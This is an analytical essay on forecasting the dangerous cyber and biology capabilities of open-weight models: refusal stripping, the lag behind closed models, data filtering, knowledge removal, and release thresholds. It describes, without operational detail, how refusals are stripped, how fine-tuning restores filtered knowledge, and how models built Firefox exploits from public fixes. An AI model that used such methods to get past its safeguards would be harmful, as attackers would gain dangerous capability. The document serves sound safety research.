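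Even with fixed weights, the result depends on how long the model works. When the time limit rises from two hours to six, Kimi K3 goes from 36 completed ExploitGym tasks to 70, and GLM-5.3 goes from 105 to 130. GLM-5.3 completes nearly three times as many tasks as Kimi K3 under the shorter limit, but less than twice as many under the longer one. GLM-5.3 also has three settings for how much it reasons before answering. Users can change both the working time and the reasoning setting without retraining the model, so a forecast that assumes too little working time will be too low.

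### Predicting across model families

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto used about 100 public models to look for measures that work for models from different developers. They found that a few underlying abilities explain most of the differences in standard test scores. Within a model family, these abilities rise steadily with the logarithm of training compute, but some families get more ability from the same compute than others.

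The method then uses weaker models to fit an S-shaped curve relating the underlying abilities to performance on a harder task, and extends the curve to stronger models. The researchers predicted how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent, using simpler tests that did not include such tasks. The method does not require knowing a new model's size or even its compute.

General test scores have a further advantage for forecasting dangerous capability. The tests consist mostly of harmless questions, which a released model usually answers, so refusal hardly affects its score. An evaluator could in principle measure the latent capability of a set of models stripped of refusal, relate it to their general scores, and use that relationship to estimate a new model's latent capability before stripping it. The estimate would be least reliable for a model like GLM-5.3, whose developer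 gave it extra training in the dangerous subject.

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones on this index by an average of four months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a longer lag for GLM-5.3 on Epoch's separate cyber index. A forecast from the general index would therefore have put open models two or three months closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than the cyber index did.

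CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. Overall, the model performed like GPT-5.2, from December 2025, but in cybersecurity it performed like Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The two organisations used different tests and compared different models, so both results could be right. A general score can evidently place an open model within a few months of the closed model it matches in cybersecurity, but the estimate may be too high or too low.

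Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* calls for research on which safety-related trends hold as models become more capable and receive more training, where those trends break down, and whether cheap experiments with a little further training can predict the results of expensive ones. One example it cites, by Panfilov and colleagues, uses the difference in two models' general capability to predict how often one can talk the other out of refusing. This forecasts how well refusal will hold, but not how much dangerous knowledge lies behind it.

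### Adding the delay before open models catch up

A forecaster can avoid most of these difficulties by starting from an existing closed model. Its developer or a government institute tests it with the safeguards off, so the result already includes the effects of size, data, reinforcement learning and everything else. The forecaster then only has to estimate when an open-weight model will match that result.

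AISI measured this delay for cybersecurity in July 2026. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from those a technically minded beginner could solve to those requiring more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a delay of four months. On the long simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 was closer to Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a delay of almost seven months. AISI considers the longer estimate weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

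For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a delay of 6 to 10 months. Both estimates come largely from harmless-looking or technical tasks that the open models attempted. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one, but the testers only had to retry a few times, so refusals did little to distort the comparison.

Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, is a good test case. AISI described its results and those of GPT-5.5 as among the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen. Adding four to seven months to the April date gives a range of August to November. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and released its weights about two weeks later, at the early end of that range.

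Whether GLM-5.3 was equivalent to Mythos Preview depends on the test. Fasano and colleagues found that it built working exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview and concluded that comparable models "have now arrived". A US government estimate that GLM-5.3 trailed leading American systems by about four months is also consistent with that conclusion. Kimi K3 fell well short of Mythos Preview; its weights were due in late July, before the predicted range began.

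Barry's result is harder to interpret because it is unclear which date to count back from. Six or seven months before GLM-5.3's release in August was January or February, before Mythos Preview existed, which would mean the forecast was too early for cyber capability as a whole. But Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described the same finding in late October as a match with the top closed models of "6-7 months ago". Six or seven months before then was late March or April, when Mythos Preview appeared. The forecast did well for building exploits, but it is less certain that it did well for the wider range of cyber skills.

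The forecast's success also depended on using the latest estimate of the delay. A forecaster who used the 2025 estimate of 6 to 10 months would have expected an equivalent between October 2026 and February 2027, at least a month too late. AISI had also warned that its July result did not predict whether open models would reproduce the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, because it had measured the delay on earlier, more gradual progress. GLM-5.3 came close, but a single case can't show that the same delay will apply to the next jump.

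The next test of this delay is on ExploitBench, where the closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.0% and 76.5% in Z.ai's August comparison, far above GLM-5.3. Both were available by mid-August, so if the same delay holds, an open-weight model should achieve similar results between December 2026 and March 2027 at the latest. If none does, either the delay has grown or it was never that short for this kind of task.

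### What could change the delay

Earlier estimates of the delay can vary widely with what is measured. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 Epoch AI estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) puts the general delay at less than a year and shrinking. These figures cover different abilities, so comparing them directly with AISI's would exaggerate how precisely anyone knows the trend.

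AISI states that its cyber results don't support conclusions about other capabilities. Biology is the most important one they leave out. A developer can check thousands of attempted exploits automatically and use the results for training, but a laboratory experiment takes people, materials and time. Open models might therefore catch up more slowly in practical biology than in cybersecurity. The delay could be shorter for answering questions about biology, because much of the written knowledge is public.

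The delay also depends on decisions that capability tests can't predict. An open equivalent becomes available only if its developer publishes the weights, and another company could wait much longer than Z.ai did or keep its model closed. Axios reports that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. If distillation has helped open developers keep up, restricting access to a strong closed model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, might slow them down by leaving them fewer outputs to learn from. GLM-5.3's quick arrival suggests that any such effect was modest in that case.

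Finally, the method forecasts the best open model at a given date, and most releases will be weaker. To find out how dangerous a particular model is, a developer still has to remove its refusals and test it. The delay is more useful to defenders, who need to know how much time they have to repair their systems.

### Why refusals make a poor forecast

Forecasts based on the behaviour of released models would have badly underestimated the danger for the 2024 families. In biology, the released Qwen-2.5 models' effective dangerous capability falls from 0.50 at 1.5B to 0.18 at 72B, about 0.19 for each tenfold increase in size. Extending that line to 720B, close to the size of the GLM models, gives −0.01, so a forecaster would expect such a model to be harmless. But between 1.5B and 72B, the score of the stripped models, which have had refusal removed, rises from 0.60 to 0.82.

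The smallest and largest released Llama models score nearly the same, which would suggest that larger models will score about the same too. More data from released versions would not correct this forecast, because their scores contain almost no information about the capability growing beneath refusal.

Refusal rates can also change between versions while a model's knowledge stays the same, as they did between the two 70B Llama models. The newer one refused more, but a developer might instead relax refusals, for example to serve security professionals, so predicting future refusals largely means predicting company policy.

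### What a forecast should report

A useful forecast names the task, the target, how much effort the user puts in, a date, and a probability. For example, "Open models will soon be able to carry out cyberattacks" is too vague to check.

An experiment with GLM-5.3 shows why these details matter. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe how they and their colleagues tested whether the model could use published Firefox fixes to attack users who had not yet received them. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. The model had up to 48 hours for each attack, which cost about $1,000 in computing. The team spent around $100,000 on similar attempts against Chrome, but these failed.

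The $1,000 figure makes the Firefox attack look cheap, but the researchers spent more than $100,000 in total on that browser, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment. An attacker starting from nothing would have to pay some of that, while one who copied a finished system would not. The target affects the forecast just as much, since the same model succeeded against Firefox and failed against Chrome. Ament and colleagues warn that better instructions or a stronger open model might still succeed against Chrome, so the failure applies only to the model and level of effort tested.

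For a stripped model, effort also includes the skill, data and computing used to remove refusals and train it further. Thinking Machines asks for estimates of how risk changes with an attacker's time, data and effort, and notes that this relationship is still poorly understood despite existing worst-case tests. A forecaster could at least give two estimates, one for a user who downloads a stripped model and runs it with ordinary tools, and one for a well-funded group that improves it.

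The forecast's uncertainty should cover more than the margin of error on a test. In the worked example, the choice between short and long tasks moves the expected date by three months, and using the 2025 delay moves it by two or three more. Neither range allows for a company deciding not to publish, or for a sudden improvement like the one between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which came out about two months apart. With releases that close together, forecasters should date their estimates and revise them after each major model, whether open or closed.

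## Can a larger model be trained without the dangerous capability?

If a developer kept dangerous material out of pretraining, a large model might know as little about it as a small one, and latent capability would no longer grow with size. Experiments on small models show that filtering can remove much of a model's knowledge of a subject, and that the effect increases with model size. They don't show that filtering alone makes larger models harder to retrain, and resistance to retraining matters more once the weights are public. In cybersecurity, a result from one very large model suggests that most of the skill survives filtering.

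### Filtering biology out of a 6.9B model

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9B models from scratch, each on 550 billion word fragments. They trained one on unfiltered text. For the others, they first removed documents about biology that could help someone create a biological threat.

The filter has two stages. First, a program searches each document for 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from papers on risky biology. More than 90% of documents contain too few of these terms to raise concern and go straight into the training set. A small language model then classifies the rest by whether they concern dangerous biology or only share some of its vocabulary. Filtering this way adds less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

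The strictest version skips the second stage and discards every document that the word search flags, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In one trial, the search caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless.

| Test | Unfiltered model | Strictest filter |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 53% | 40% |
| WMDP biology, without the guessable questions | 43% | 35% |
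| WMDP biology, answer options not shown | 36% | 24% |
| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 45% | 43% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% |

The filtered model scored 40% on the full biology test, below the 46% earned by always picking the longest answer, so much of its score may come from clues in the options. With the options hidden, it did no better than chance. After correcting for guessing, its estimated knowledge on the reduced set of questions was 13%, about half the unfiltered model's 24%. Filtering slightly reduced general ability. A milder filter, which used the second stage for part of the training, avoided this loss and lowered the biology scores by nearly as much.

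Filtering therefore reduces the capability that refusal training only hides.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million fragments of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. Further training on unrelated, harmless text quickly undid those safeguards but didn't raise the filtered models' biology scores at all. A firm that adapts a filtered model to its own business is therefore unlikely to teach it the dangerous knowledge by accident.

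Still, 300 million fragments is only about 1/1,800 of the models' pretraining data, and the retraining took 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can afford to retrain a model a little can probably afford to retrain it more. They expect good training material to be harder to get than computing power, since even the fairly harmless WMDP material was expensive to produce, and dangerous material would require rarer expertise. Nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

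A filtered model can also use information supplied in its prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding another safeguard after pretraining prevented this, but no model withstood retraining combined with text supplied in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model may add little. This is convincing when the person needs a single fact, but less so when the model can search for dozens of papers, reconcile them and explain the result to a beginner. Larger models are likely to be better at this.

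### Does filtering work better on larger models?

Anthropic's researchers found a smaller effect. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with and without text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. The researchers call this a 33% reduction because they count only the score above the 25% expected from guessing, which fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores for general knowledge, code and prose didn't fall significantly.

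The unfiltered model knew so little that the result is weak evidence about a model that answers 85% of the questions correctly. Chen and colleagues call the model medium-sized without giving its parameter count, and they left retraining to future work. They also found that a filter's quality is hard to judge in advance. The classifier that best recognised harmful documents in a trial made the filter worse when they added it, possibly because the trial used documents written by a language model, which differ from real web pages.

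Two studies from 2026 compare models of several sizes, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared the usual practice of discarding whole documents with a finer filter that removes only the medical words and phrases. They then estimated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as each filtered model. To match their largest model, an unfiltered one would need about a thirtieth of the computing used to train it with document filtering, and less than a 7,000th with the finer filter.

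These factors are easier to interpret as model sizes. Rathi and Radford increased the training text in proportion to the parameters, so training compute grows with the square of model size. A thirtyfold loss of compute is therefore equivalent to making the model about 5.5 times smaller, and a 7,000-fold loss to making it about 84 times smaller. In medicine, the 1.8B model trained with the finer filter was roughly as good as a 21-million-parameter model trained without filtering.

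Whether that would be enough for a very large model depends on how the factor changes with size, and it rose with size for both kinds of filter. If it stayed at 5.5 for document filtering, Llama-3.1-405B would become equivalent to something like a 74B model, and the 70B Llama models score only two or three points lower than the 405B in biology. Over the sizes tested, the filtered models still got better at medicine as they grew, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones.

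The results for retraining are less encouraging. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed less retraining, relative to their pretraining, to catch up with unfiltered ones. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) counted how many fragments of medical text a model had to be retrained on before it could predict such text as well as its unfiltered counterpart. They also tested suppression, a further defence that interrupts pretraining at regular intervals to make the model worse at predicting medical documents. The table gives the results in millions of fragments.

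| Parameters | Document filtering | Finer filtering | Document filtering, then removal after pretraining | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

With document filtering alone, the largest model needed slightly less retraining than the smallest. Because it was also pretrained on about nine times as much text, the retraining needed fell about twelvefold as a share of pretraining. With suppression, the amount of retraining needed rose more than fivefold across the range of model sizes, although the researchers changed the suppression strength for the largest model, which makes the last step harder to compare. Even with suppression, the largest model caught up after retraining on text equal to about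 0.01% of the amount used in its pretraining.

These amounts are far below the 300 million fragments that the *Deep Ignorance* models resisted, probably in part because the studies measured different things. A model may learn to predict medical papers well from their vocabulary and style long before it has learned enough facts to answer questions. The table is therefore better evidence of how resistance changes with size than of how much training it takes to restore dangerous knowledge.

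The evidence from larger models is hard to interpret. OpenAI said it filtered the pretraining data of its gpt-oss models, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Yet after OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning, the 120B model scored roughly as well as human experts on written questions about biological threats. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's study as a case where filtering was ineffective, but suspect that the details of the filter matter. OpenAI has not published an otherwise identical unfiltered gpt-oss, so outsiders can't tell whether the model would have scored higher without the filter.

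### Removing knowledge after pretraining

A developer often discovers a dangerous capability only when it tests the finished model, and retraining from scratch on filtered data would be expensive. The developer can instead try to remove the knowledge from the existing weights, but modest further training has often restored such knowledge.

Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tested existing methods by trying to remove harmless abilities, such as recalling capital cities and film directors or programming in Perl, from public models with 67 million to 8 billion parameters. They wanted a method that removed the ability, withstood attempts to restore it and left related skills intact. No method they tested did all three.

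Some apparent successes depended on how the researchers posed the questions. Two models refused all 159 geography questions, including one about the capital of Canada. When the researchers offered candidate answers that included the right one, the models picked it 91% of the time, compared with 96% for the original model. This method was of doubtful practical use, because the candidates came from a smaller model whose most frequent answer was right slightly more often than their picks across the whole set. But the experiment shows that a model can recognise a fact it won't state, so an evaluator who asks only open questions may wrongly conclude that the knowledge is gone.

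The programming experiments showed a conflict between precision and durability. A narrow change to the model reduced its Perl ability in all five runs while keeping damage to other skills within the researchers' limits. But in every run, training on just eight examples restored at least half of the lost performance. Broader changes often damaged Bash, another programming language, before they had removed enough Perl. They could also take effect suddenly. In one run, the share of Perl problems solved fell from 46% to 11% within six training steps, which left little chance to stop at the right moment.

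Publishing the model can undo the removal, because developers usually store released weights with fewer digits than they use in training. Rounding can cancel very small changes made during the removal. If developers test only the training copy, the released model may therefore have more of the capability than they measured.

Proud and Fram didn't compare one method across a range of sizes, so their results don't show whether knowledge is harder to remove from larger models. They do support preferring data filtering to knowledge removal, as the 2026 Singapore Consensus does. This statement of research priorities, by more than 100 contributors, describes careful selection and filtering of training data as the safeguard currently hardest to strip from a released model, and lists reliable removal of knowledge as something researchers still need to develop (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues,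 2026).

### Biology and cybersecurity

Filtering can succeed only if the dangerous capability depends on material that the developer can identify and do without. Thinking Machines, the developer of the Inkling models, suggests that much of biology meets this condition. It hypothesizes that a large part of biological knowledge consists of specific experimental findings, such as which conditions or reagents work. A model learns these from particular documents and can't easily infer them by general reasoning, so a developer might be able to withhold them without affecting ordinary use.

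The company says this challenges the common assumption that dangerous capabilities arise automatically as models become more intelligent. Cybersecurity may be different, though the company does not claim this. A program's code contains much of the information needed to attack it, and a model can run the program to test possible attacks. Anyone who asks a model to attack a program also has to give it access to that program, much as the *Deep Ignorance* researchers supplied the missing abstracts. Finding a flaw to repair it takes many of the same skills as finding one to exploit it, and Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an open problem for filtering.

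Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, is the largest public test of this approach. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from both the training text and the reinforcement learning exercises, hoping to make the model worse at finding and exploiting flaws while keeping its general programming skill. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) puts the model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. It scored 81% on the company's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures. Its predecessor had scored 33%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

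The measures doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but they removed only about a sixth of its improvement over its predecessor (9.5 of 57.5 percentage points). Percentages can understate a change near the top of a scale, and in log-odds the measures removed about a quarter of the improvement.

The simplest explanation is that much of the model's hacking skill comes from general programming ability. Moonshot's filter may also have missed relevant material, and the scores don't show which explanation is right. They also don't show how easily a user could restore the lost 9.5 points by training the model on hacking tasks, which are easier to find than dangerous biological data.

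Cyber skill seems to depend on more than general ability. Practice on cyber tasks seems to have contributed to GLM-5.3's large lead over GLM-5.2, so a developer that leaves out such practice can probably avoid some of the danger. Biology isn't perfectly separable from other knowledge. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, document filtering aimed at medicine also made the model worse at biology questions, while its results on other subjects hardly changed. The two fields probably differ only in degree, but no study has applied equally thorough filters to both in the same model.

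### Could a larger model work out the missing facts?

The main objection to Thinking Machines' hypothesis, which it raises itself, is that a model with strong general reasoning might work out what the developer filtered out. The model could combine facts from permitted textbooks or recognise that a method from harmless research would also work on something dangerous. No filter could prevent this without removing much of ordinary science. The objection is weaker where the answer depends on an experiment whose result nobody could have predicted, but a capable model could still narrow the possibilities, leaving the user fewer experiments to run.

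A larger model might also learn more from the documents a filter misses, because larger models often need fewer examples to learn something. Even a filter that catches 98% of relevant documents leaves one in fifty. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but they warn that this trend could reverse beyond some size and call for tests on models larger than 7B parameters.

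Researchers could settle the question by training one family of models at several sizes, such as 1B, 8B and 70B parameters, with a filtered and an unfiltered version at each size. Apart from the filtering, the two versions should train on the same mixture and amount of text. After undoing any refusal training, the researchers would measure each model's dangerous capability before further training, after retraining on a fixed amount of relevant text, and with useful documents in the prompt. The tests would need to include written answers as well as multiple-choice questions.

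If the filtered models stayed close to chance at every size, even after retraining, filtering would have stopped latent capability from growing with size. If their scores rose in parallel with those of the unfiltered models, filtering would only have delayed the danger until developers trained larger models. If the gap between the two narrowed as size increased, that would mean the larger models were recovering what the filter had removed.

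Repeating the experiment with a stricter filter could show how larger models gained the capability despite the first one. If the 70B model's score then fell sharply, it had probably been learning from documents that the first filter missed. If the score barely changed, the model was more likely working out the answers from permitted material. The same experiment with cybersecurity data would test whether dangerous material is really harder to separate from harmless material in that field.

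The main obstacle is the cost of computing. One training run for *Deep Ignorance* took about 15,600 processor-hours. A model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text, would need roughly 100 times as many, and the experiment requires at least two such models. Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told Fortune that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could afford this kind of work but are "incredibly secretive" about how they train their models.

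## What should release thresholds be based on?

A release threshold that tests models as their developers mean to publish them can block the less dangerous of two models and allow the more dangerous one. Suppose a regulator used such tests to bar any open-weight model that scored above 0.40 for effective dangerous capability in biology. Qwen-2.5-1.5B would fail at about 0.50, and Qwen-2.5-72B would pass at about 0.18. With their refusals stripped, however, the small model scores about 0.60 and the large one about 0.82.

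The developer could also get the 1.5B model approved without making it any safer in the hands of a determined user. The released model refuses a quarter of the biological requests. Training it to refuse just over 40% would bring its score below 0.40 and leave its knowledge of biology intact.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger protection or withholds a release. For open weights, the best basis is stripped capability, since that is what a release makes available. Training compute is useful for deciding which models need testing. Released behaviour matters mainly for hosted models. Marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that from existing models and tools, helps in judging whether withholding a model would achieve anything.

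### Compute as a trigger for testing

Before a training run starts, the developer knows roughly how much compute it will use, and an auditor can check the figure against the company's records. The figure doesn't depend on a tester's skill or choice of questions. Ranking the two Qwen models by compute also puts them in the right order, since pretraining the 72B model took about 48 times as much compute as pretraining the other.

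Comparisons between model families are much less reliable. A limit of 10²⁵ operations of pretraining compute would apply to Llama-3.1-405B, which never broke into Meta's simulated network, but not to GLM-5 (about 6.5 × 10²⁴), whose successor GLM-5.3 builds working exploits. Counting the reinforcement learning behind GLM-5.3 would raise its total, but the total would reach the limit only if that training used more than half as much compute as the original pretraining.

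The amount of capability a given amount of compute produces also changes as training becomes more efficient. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* therefore recommends using compute as "a floor, not a ceiling" when deciding how strictly to control a model. A very large training run justifies some controls, but a smaller one doesn't show that a model is harmless. The paper gives more weight to direct tests of dangerous capability, which cost more.

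### Reporting results with and without safeguards

A model's released behaviour is a reasonable basis for decisions about a hosted model, because its users have to get past the safeguards. Released behaviour is also informative when a model does badly, as the GLM models did when they attempted all of Irregular's attack scenarios. A good result is less useful for an open-weight model, because users can remove the refusals that produced it.

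*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should report results from both before and after they apply safeguards. The "before" results come from a version of the model that refuses nothing. Refusal training is often mixed in with other training, so such a version may not exist, and the company then has to make one for the test.

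Their argument rests on four possible combinations of results:

| Dangerous capability without safeguards? | Refusal with safeguards | Hosted release | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Strong | Probably safe | Probably safe |
| No | Weak | May be safe | May be safe |
| Yes | Strong | May be safe with restrictions | Unsafe |
| Yes | Weak | Unsafe until safeguards improve | Unsafe |

For open weights, release thresholds should be based almost entirely on capability without safeguards. The developer can still use the refusal results to learn something about its next model. For example, if a harmless model rarely refuses, the same safeguards may fail on a later model with dangerous capabilities. If the danger level for stripped models were 0.70, Qwen-2.5-1.5B would be in the second row of the table and Qwen-2.5-72B in the third. Publishing both results would have prevented the regulator's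 mistake.

When Bowen and colleagues reviewed companies' reports in early 2025, few covered both versions. OpenAI's report on o1 came closest, with detailed comparisons. Anthropic used a "low-refusal" version for its tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but it was unclear how often that version still refused. Google reported dangerous-capability results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards, although customers could fine-tune the model on data of their choice.

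Meta described some of its cyber tests as running "without guardrails", but the models still refused some requests. This is worse than disclosing that the guardrails were only partly removed, because a reader would mistake the refusals for a lack of ability.

The researchers want companies to give full results to approved government bodies and to publish at least whether a model crossed each threshold. Some secrecy is reasonable, since detailed results could show attackers which models are worth stripping of their refusals. The case for secrecy is weaker after an open release, when anyone with enough computing power can run the tests.

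### How hard should evaluators try?

A practical weakness of a threshold on stripped capability is that the score depends on who does the stripping. Llama-3.3-70B's four stripped versions scored between about 0.53 and 0.81 in biology, so the model could pass or fail a limit of 0.70. A developer that wants to publish its model also has a reason to stop after a poor attempt at stripping it.

A workable rule would need a minimum standard, such as a version of the model that refuses almost nothing and does as well as the original on harmless tasks. The rule could also let an independent group try to make a better version.

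The rule would also have to specify how much extra training evaluators should give the model after removing refusal. An attacker with an unlimited budget could teach almost any model almost anything, so the threshold has to be set for an attacker with a particular amount of money, data and skill.

Developers also can't measure a model's stripped capability until the model exists. By then they may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars and announced a release date, which makes it harder to act on a bad result.

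### What the companies' own frameworks test

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical. In biology, the High level, which gpt-oss stayed below, is based on how a model's help to novices compares with the tools available in 2021. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can automate either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. A High model needs strong safeguards before deployment, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

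The levels describe what a model can do, and developers add safeguards in response. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity without safeguards. Testing gpt-oss after worst-case fine-tuning fitted this approach of assessing capability separately from safeguards.

For an open-weight model, strong safeguards would have to survive modification, which ordinary refusal training does not. So under this framework, a High rating should in practice prevent an open release unless the developer finds a much more durable safeguard.

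Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, still applied the existing levels. It rated the closed model Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to reach that level.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, an undated second version of its safety policy, is more explicit about open weights. Meta usually assigns a risk level by testing a version without safeguards, which it may fine-tune to stop refusing. If it might publish the weights, it also trains the model in the dangerous subject to estimate an upper limit on its capability. When it then tests the safeguards, it assumes attackers can train the model further.

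In cybersecurity, Meta starts with simple hacking challenges of several types. A model that solves fewer than 75% of the challenges in every type, within ten attempts at each, counts as moderate risk or lower. A model that reaches 75% on any type provisionally counts as high risk, and Meta will not deploy it until harder tests are complete. This threshold is sensitive, because a model with only a 13% chance of success per attempt would reach 75% in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75).

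The harder tests include breaking into a corporate network without setting off standard alarms. Kimi K3's one success on The Last Ones would not pass this test, because the simulation doesn't penalise triggering alarms. Another example of high risk is working code that exploits a critical flaw in popular software. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox might come close, but Meta's underlying concern is previously unknown flaws, and GLM-5.3 worked from published fixes.

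Meta allows deployment of a high-risk model only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Its example for biology is a model that refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time on a test called BioTIER, and at least 40% of the time under each of a set of typical attacks. These figures would be weak evidence about an open-weight model if the attacks only involved clever wording. The requirement to consider further training is therefore the important one, and it could soon matter in practice. According to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), Meta announced in August that it planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market.

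*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* explains that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also use capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and deployment controls. Both companies keep their strongest models closed, so the nearest equivalent to an open release is theft of the weights. A thief could remove refusals as easily as someone who downloaded an open model, which is a reason to base security too on what a model can do without them. The practices that Bowen and colleagues criticised date from early 2025 or before, and both companies have released several generations of models since.

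### Thresholds designed for open weights

Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and the developer Z.ai published a more specialised policy in November 2026. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) covers only open models whose dangerous capabilities approach or match those of frontier models. It focuses on misuse and accidents because Tse, Galeev and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release increases the risk of humans losing control of AI.

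They first ask developers to estimate a model's likely safety gap before training it, and to take that estimate into account when choosing the model's size and how much to spend on safety training. They cite the finding by Dombrowski and colleagues that the gap widens with scale. Estimating the gap this early would deal with the timing problem, since a developer could change its plans before spending most of the money.

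But the estimate will be rough, because size predicts danger poorly across different training methods. A developer has an advantage over outsiders because it can train small models with the same data and methods as the planned one, remove their refusals, and measure how their dangerous capability grows with size. The evidence is strongest for this kind of comparison, between sizes within a single family.

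Developers should forecast the stripped score first, and then the gap between it and the released model's score, because weaker refusal training would shrink the gap without making the model safer. The gap shows how much a test of the released model would understate the model's dangerous capability.

Once the model exists, Tse and colleagues want developers to assess the most dangerous capability that a well-resourced actor could extract from it by fine-tuning. They distinguish four kinds of user:

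- Ordinary users run models as they find them and copy published tricks for getting past refusals.
- Skilled developers can modify a model with public tools on a single machine.
- Professional teams can retrain a whole model and build systems around it.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data and computing power comparable to a developer's own.

Testing for the strongest group makes sense even when most users are in the weakest, because ordinary users can download a model whose refusals a professional team has stripped. The largest models still require expensive hardware, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors. The hardware requirement limits who can run a stripped model at home, but someone could still rent the hardware or offer the model as a service.

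Under the framework, capability thresholds should also be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones. A developer can't monitor an open model or choose who uses it, so the same capability is more likely to cause harm. Tse and colleagues do not say how much lower the thresholds should be. They recommend an overall judgement of the model's capability, the people who might misuse it, the conditions in which they would use it, and society's ability to withstand the damage.

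Testing a version of the model with refusal fully removed already accounts for capability that the released version doesn't show. Lowering the threshold for that reason as well would count the same risk twice. A lower threshold is still justified, even with perfect tests, because developers lose the ability to monitor and control the model once its weights are released.

Tse and colleagues suggest that the same model could be acceptable in a society with good cyber defences and unacceptable in one without them. Yet a developer that publishes weights can't confine them to well-defended countries, so a cautious threshold based on society's resilience would have to consider the least prepared places the model could be used against. Open release can also improve resilience by giving defenders a model they can adapt, but that helps only if they move faster than attackers.

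The framework sorts models into three zones. A green model can be released with fully open weights, provided that its stripped and maliciously fine-tuned versions also pose a broadly acceptable risk. For a yellow model, the developer should restrict or stage access. For a red model, the developer suspends the release. Developers should test again whenever they materially change the training, tools or form of release. The move from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 would qualify, since further training on the same base more than doubled the ExploitBench score.

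### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Tse and colleagues illustrate their approach to release with GLM-5.3. After the vetted security partners began their evaluations, Z.ai widened access by offering the model through its own service. It published the weights only once it had finished its safety evaluations and preparations, about two weeks after the announcement.

Staging a release gives outside testers a chance to find serious problems while the developer can still hold the weights back, and gives defenders time to use the model before attackers can modify it. Two weeks is enough to find and repair some flaws, but many organisations take longer to install the repairs.

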